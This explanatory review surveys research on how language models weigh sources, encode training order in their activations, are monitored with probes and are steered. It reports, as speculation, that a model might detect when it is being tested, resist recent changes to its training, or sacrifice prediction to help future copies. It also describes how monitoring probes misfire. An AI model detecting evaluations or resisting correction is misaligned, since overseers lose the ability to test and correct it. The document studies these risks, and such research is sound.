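The researchers tested this by using a linear probe to predict, from the model's activations on a question about an alias, which tag the alias's definition had carried. With the usual order of tag, alias and name, the probe did no better than chance, even though IML was present. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The failure with the usual order doesn't rule out that the model stores the tag in a more complicated form, but it makes it unlikely that the model looks up the tag to determine whether to use a definition.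 In his 2024 summary, Krasheninnikov called selective retrieval "wrong / incomplete as stated".

A simpler interpretation is that the model learns that one tag means "is" and the other "is not". The authors find this helpful but do not think it would have let them predict the result, because the second stage does not reward the model for acting on those meanings. They also skipped the first stage and used the actual words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model internalized the "is" statements better when tested with direct questions, but not when tested with questions about attributes such as a person's country.

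### What the authors infer for safety

Krasheninnikov and colleagues see a possible benefit in teaching models which sources to rely on, but the same process could also go wrong. Conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings often support one another, so a model might treat them as reliable because they help it predict so much other text.

Their larger concern is that models may learn more from their training data than developers expect. If the data includes descriptions of how companies train and test AI systems, a model might apply them to itself and work out when it is being tested. The authors suggest this could be a reason to remove some of these descriptions.

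They also consider whether a model could adopt principles of reasoning just by reading about them. Their example is functional decision theory, which encourages an agent to cooperate with others that reason in a similar way. A language model is normally trained only to predict the next piece of text. A model that adopted this theory might predict the current text less well to make later text easier for its future copies to predict. They did not test this in their experiments.

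The experiments also don't show how much the effect matters in practice. The tags were simple and, in the main test, perfectly reliable, whereas real sources are right about some things and wrong about others, and the same claim may appear in thousands of places. The authors acknowledge that they used only toy datasets, had no conclusive explanation and did not formally define internalization.

### How later work reads the result

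The closest early parallel came from Berglund and colleagues, who fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions without a source, which showed which outlet was right. The researchers then tested the model on the other 20. It gave TechNews's description in 92% of cases when TechNews had been right 75% of the time, and in 60% when the two outlets had been equally reliable. This extends the finding to a much larger model, but only for recalling descriptions. Early tests of whether the model would behave as described were inconclusive.

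Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, interpret both results as abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Just as a person who sees a wet lawn may infer that it has rained, a model that sees answers matching one source and contradicting another may infer that the first source is reliable. This describes the first stage well, but does not explain how the inference changes what the model learns from new definitions. Their experiments tested whether models trained only on descriptions of a fictional chatbot could identify it from its behaviour, not whether models learn to trust sources. When shown example replies, GPT-4o succeeded for one of three chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini for none.

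A test with more realistic documents found little sign that apparent credibility matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Rewriting the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones or none made no difference to how far the model accepted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened its belief on some tests, but also made the documents more generic.

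This was not a direct replication, because the model had no first stage in which to learn that particular sources were reliable. The documents also agreed with one another, so their consistency and repetition may have mattered more than their source. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that IML has a large effect on what models learn from ordinary documents.

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that reported invented events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, while repeatedly warning that they were false. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's average rate of belief in such claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Yet models recognised the claims as false when the same documents were in the prompt. IML can make a model internalize a doubtful statement less, but this result suggests that labelling a statement as false is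 a poor way to stop the model from learning it.

Models' trust in sources within a prompt is also easy to disrupt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

A more direct test of IML at scale would label documents by source throughout a model's initial training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li that comes close. In that experiment, adding a fixed string to useful training documents helped a model answer questions about them, although documents counted as useful based on how often their subject appeared, not on whether they were accurate. Some existing models have been trained with labels such as web domains, but *The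 SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for how well models judge sources, describes them as small proofs of concept.

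## What a model's activations reveal

In the experiments on reliable sources, a linear probe usually could not identify from a model's activations which tag a definition had carried. But in *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a clear trace of the order in which a model had learned things.

### Six datasets in a known order

The researchers needed a model whose training order they knew, so they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, again replacing each person's name with a random alias. They split the people into six groups and trained the model on one group at a time, making five passes (epochs) through each group's data. The only systematic difference between the groups was when the model trained on them.

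They then asked the model about aliases from every group, using a question that had not appeared in training, such as "What does xyz mean?" They recorded the activations at a given layer (one of the model's 16 processing steps) and a given token (a short piece of text). Every alias had the same number of tokens, so the recordings came from matching positions.

Averaging the activations over all the aliases in a group gives one point per group, its centroid. Call these c₁ to c₆, in order of training. To place them on a line, the researchers calculated the difference c₁ − c₆ for two training runs and four test questions, and averaged the results. If u is this average scaled to length 1, a centroid's position along the line is

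cᵢ · u.

The six positions fell exactly in the order of training. The calculation separates c₁ from c₆, but it does not force the other four into the correct order between them. The same line also ordered the groups in two further runs, which had new aliases and were not used to calculate it. Even a line based only on c₅ − c₆ put the earlier groups in order. Lines based on neighbouring early groups, such as c₁ − c₂, misplaced a few.

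Copies of the model saved after each stage show how the order arises. The centroids of groups the model has not yet trained on lie at one end of the line. Training on a group moves its centroid to the other end, and training on later groups moves it back behind theirs.

The lines from separate runs were also nearly parallel. The authors take this as a sign that the direction existed before fine-tuning, since separate runs would probably have created different directions. They considered one explanation for this: if documents on the same topic tended to come close together in initial training, keeping track of recent topics would help a model predict the next document. They find this less plausible because developers normally shuffle that data.

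### How much a probe can recover

Averages can differ even when most individual cases overlap, and here the overlap was large. The researchers therefore trained probes on 80% of the aliases from two groups and tested them on the other 20%. The table gives the percentage that the probes classified correctly, where chance is 50%.

| | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
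| Stage 1 | 52 | 59 | 71 | 84 | 91 |
| Stage 2 | | 53 | 65 | 80 | 90 |
| Stage 3 | | | 55 | 73 | 85 |
| Stage 4 | | | | 62 | 78 |
| Stage 5 | | | | | 62 |

The activations separate recent material from old material well but barely separate the two oldest stages, so they give only a rough measure of the material's age.

The probe's accuracy dropped to 50% when the model had trained on all six datasets mixed together from the start, when it had not been fine-tuned at all, and when the researchers shuffled the labels used to train the probe. The main findings held for Qwen2.5 models and for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. They also held for more natural data, with aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and thousands of different phrasings. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

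The researchers also tested whether a model could itself report which stage of training an alias came from. They took a model fine-tuned in two stages and trained it further to answer this question. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of this extra training. An early workshop version of the paper, *Language models’ activations linearly encode training-order recency*, reported about the same figure. A model can therefore be trained to use this information, but the test does not show that models use it without such training.

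The signal was much weaker for individual training examples. In another experiment, every person appeared in both stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified the stage in which the model had seen a given question only about 60% of the time. The stronger signal seems to reflect when the model learned about a person rather than when it read a particular sentence.

### Is it really recency?

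To find out what the direction measures, the researchers added a seventh training stage that repeated one of the six datasets. The repeated dataset moved to the "most recent" end, so the direction can't be measuring when the model was first trained on a dataset. Sometimes the neighbouring datasets moved with it and their order reversed. Training on a dataset for 15 epochs instead of five also moved it further towards the recent end.

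The next test is harder to square with recency. The researchers trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together. By the end, it had seen every group equally recently, and nothing in this training rewarded it for keeping them apart. Yet the centroids were still in their original order, though closer together, and probes could still distinguish the first group from the last about 63% of the time. (The weaker signal for exact questions disappeared.)

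The direction may reflect how long ago, on average, the model encountered a person in training. If so, each mixed epoch should have made the groups more alike, but accuracy stayed mostly flat after the first few. Krasheninnikov and his coauthors suggest that training may leave the distinction in place because it does no harm, which could explain why the signal survives but not what it measures.

A simpler explanation is that the model predicts recently learned material better, and the probes detect this. An outside commenter suggested it in *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a short post about an experiment on the same model. The commenter used a linear function of the activations to estimate how strongly the model had predicted each token just before reading it, and this accounted for more than 60% of the variation in most layers in the second half of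 the model. A probe for training order might therefore be measuring prediction errors, but the post did not test whether it does.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues had tested explanations of this kind by balancing their data. For each alias, they calculated six statistics about the activations, such as their overall size, and seven about the model's output, such as how uncertain it was about the next token. They then took each set in turn, grouped aliases with similar values, and discarded some until every group contained as many early aliases as late ones. A probe that relied on these statistics should then have done little better than chance.

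At all but two of the last ten token positions, the new probes did about as well as probes trained on equally small random samples. Balancing how well the model had predicted the preceding tokens, which is close to what the commenter measured, also made almost no difference at most positions. Balancing features of the text that the model would go on to write, such as its variety, had the largest general effect, lowering accuracy by several percentage points at most positions.

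These results count against the simplest version of the commenter's explanation, but they don't rule out confidence as a factor, because a probe could pick up some aspect of it that the chosen statistics miss. The authors found that the direction separating people the model was trained on from people it wasn't also puts the six groups in order, and they suggest both patterns may reflect how models represent confidence.

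The September 2025 preprint did not explain what causes the effect. In the final abstract, for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Krasheninnikov and colleagues still say that simple differences in activation size, error or confidence do not seem to explain it. In his conference slides, Krasheninnikov announces a "mechanistic study of what the discovered axis encodes", which the preprint did not include.

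### Traces of order in other models

*Fresh in memory* used only fine-tuning on artificial data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found traces of the order in which models saw ordinary, shuffled text during their initial training. They wanted a way to prove that one language model derives from another. Their test takes a sample of the original model's training examples and checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probabilities to the later ones. An unrelated model should show no such pattern, because the order was random.

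They applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all versions of Pythia or OLMo, another family of open models. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong correlation by chance was around one in 100 million or less, so the traces had survived fine-tuning.

Potts, one of the co-authors, argues in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (2026) that the pattern comes from gradual forgetting, since older examples have had more time to fade. In one experiment, OLMo-2 7B trained once on a new passage. Its error on the passage fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55. An earlier study of Pythia found that memorised passages were spread evenly over training, but it counted only passages that the model could reproduce word for word. Potts thinks this strict standard hid the effect.

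This makes it more plausible that training order leaves traces outside the alias experiments, but it also supports the premise of the rival explanation, that models predict recent material better. Because the probabilities of single examples are noisy, the pattern appears only across many of them, so the test does not show that a model could identify when it learned a particular fact.

The alias experiments may exaggerate how strongly a model's activations record the order of its training, because the datasets were narrow and more varied training might leave a weaker record. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations in ways that reveal the subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed these shifts.

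In a September 2025 summary, Krasheninnikov speculated that a model might use such a record to detect recent changes to itself, and perhaps to resist them. For example, it might treat a newly taught belief differently from its older knowledge. No experiment in the paper shows a model doing this, and the models named the training stage only after being trained to do so. The researchers left to future work what happens when information from different stages conflicts, and whether developers could make a newly taught belief look old.

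### Detecting high-stakes conversations

Probes can also serve the more immediate purpose of monitoring how people use a model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's actions or answers could have substantial real-world consequences. Examples include requests for medical or investment advice. A high-stakes conversation need not involve wrongdoing by the user or the model.

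The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write the training examples. When they asked it directly for high- and low-stakes messages, certain words gave away the stakes too often. They instead had GPT-4o invent situations first, then write messages for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. One low-stakes example is a furious complaint about friends who cannot decide where to have dinner. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those with middling or uncertain ratings. They also removed messages that a simple word-counting program could classify too easily.

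The probes used activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They scored each token, and the six types differed in how they turned these scores into a prediction for the whole conversation. One used only the last token's score. Another took the highest score, and a variant took the highest average over a stretch of neighbouring tokens. The other three averaged the scores of all tokens, either equally, with more weight on high scores ("softmax") or with learned weights ("attention"). These three did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

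The researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, which included medical records, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well when the researchers prompted or fine-tuned them for the same task. Models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better.

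The probes needed about a millionth of the computation, because Llama had already produced the activations while answering the user. Only someone who runs the model and can access its activations can save computation this way.

AUROC makes the probes look more dependable than they would be if used alone. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them, miss 57 and wrongly flag 99 others.

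McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter. A probe scores every conversation, and a language model also examines those with scores closest to the median. For most of the language models they tried, this gave better results with the same compute, or equal results with a half to a third of it. The combined system did not beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The test data may also have favoured this design. Half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median score was probably near the boundary between high-stakes and ordinary conversations. In real use, where high-stakes conversations may be rare, the median would fall among ordinary ones, and the system would need another way to choose the doubtful cases.

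A small amount of data from the setting where the probes would operate improved their results considerably. Just 32 examples helped, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra data, so it is unclear whether they or the probes would benefit more.

Some of the probe's mistakes show that it still relied on individual words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed "emergency". Jokes could lower a serious message's score, as could placing a harmful request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned to predict what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. Human annotators agreed substantially with those labels, sometimes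 more than they agreed with one another.

### Why steering vectors are unreliable

Researchers can also change a model's activations to change what it does. A steering vector is a list of numbers that they add to the activations while the model generates text, to make some behaviour more likely. Like the line in *Fresh in memory*, it relies on the idea that the difference between two averages can point in a meaningful direction.

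In the method that Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied, each training example is a question x with two possible answers. One, y⁺, shows the behaviour and the other, y⁻, does not. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "yes" as y⁺ and "no" as y⁻. If a(x, y) stands for the activations when the model reads the question with a given answer, the steering vector is

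s = average of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)].

The researchers then add λs to the activations when the model answers new questions, where λ sets the strength.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had reported that steering often has the opposite of the intended effect. Braun and his co-authors, with Krasheninnikov as last author, wanted to know why. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour or attitude. Steering worked on average, but it made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

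Changing the prompts used to create the vectors did not solve the problem. The researchers tried seven kinds of prompts, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or filled-in answers. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, yet none of the seven kinds was clearly better than the rest.

The behaviour itself mattered more. Steering was more reliable when the differences a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻) for individual questions pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average may represent few of them well. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters along the vector. Developers could check both properties before relying on a vector.

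Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), extends this work. It attributes the unreliability to adding the same vector every time, when the model may represent the behaviour in a way that no single direction captures. The results fit this explanation, but they are correlations between datasets, and both studies used one model and multiple-choice questions. Braun and colleagues were also unsure whether their findings would apply to more flexible methods, including one that Krasheninnikov and Krueger studied in 2024. Those methods use matrices, so the change they make can depend on the existing activations.
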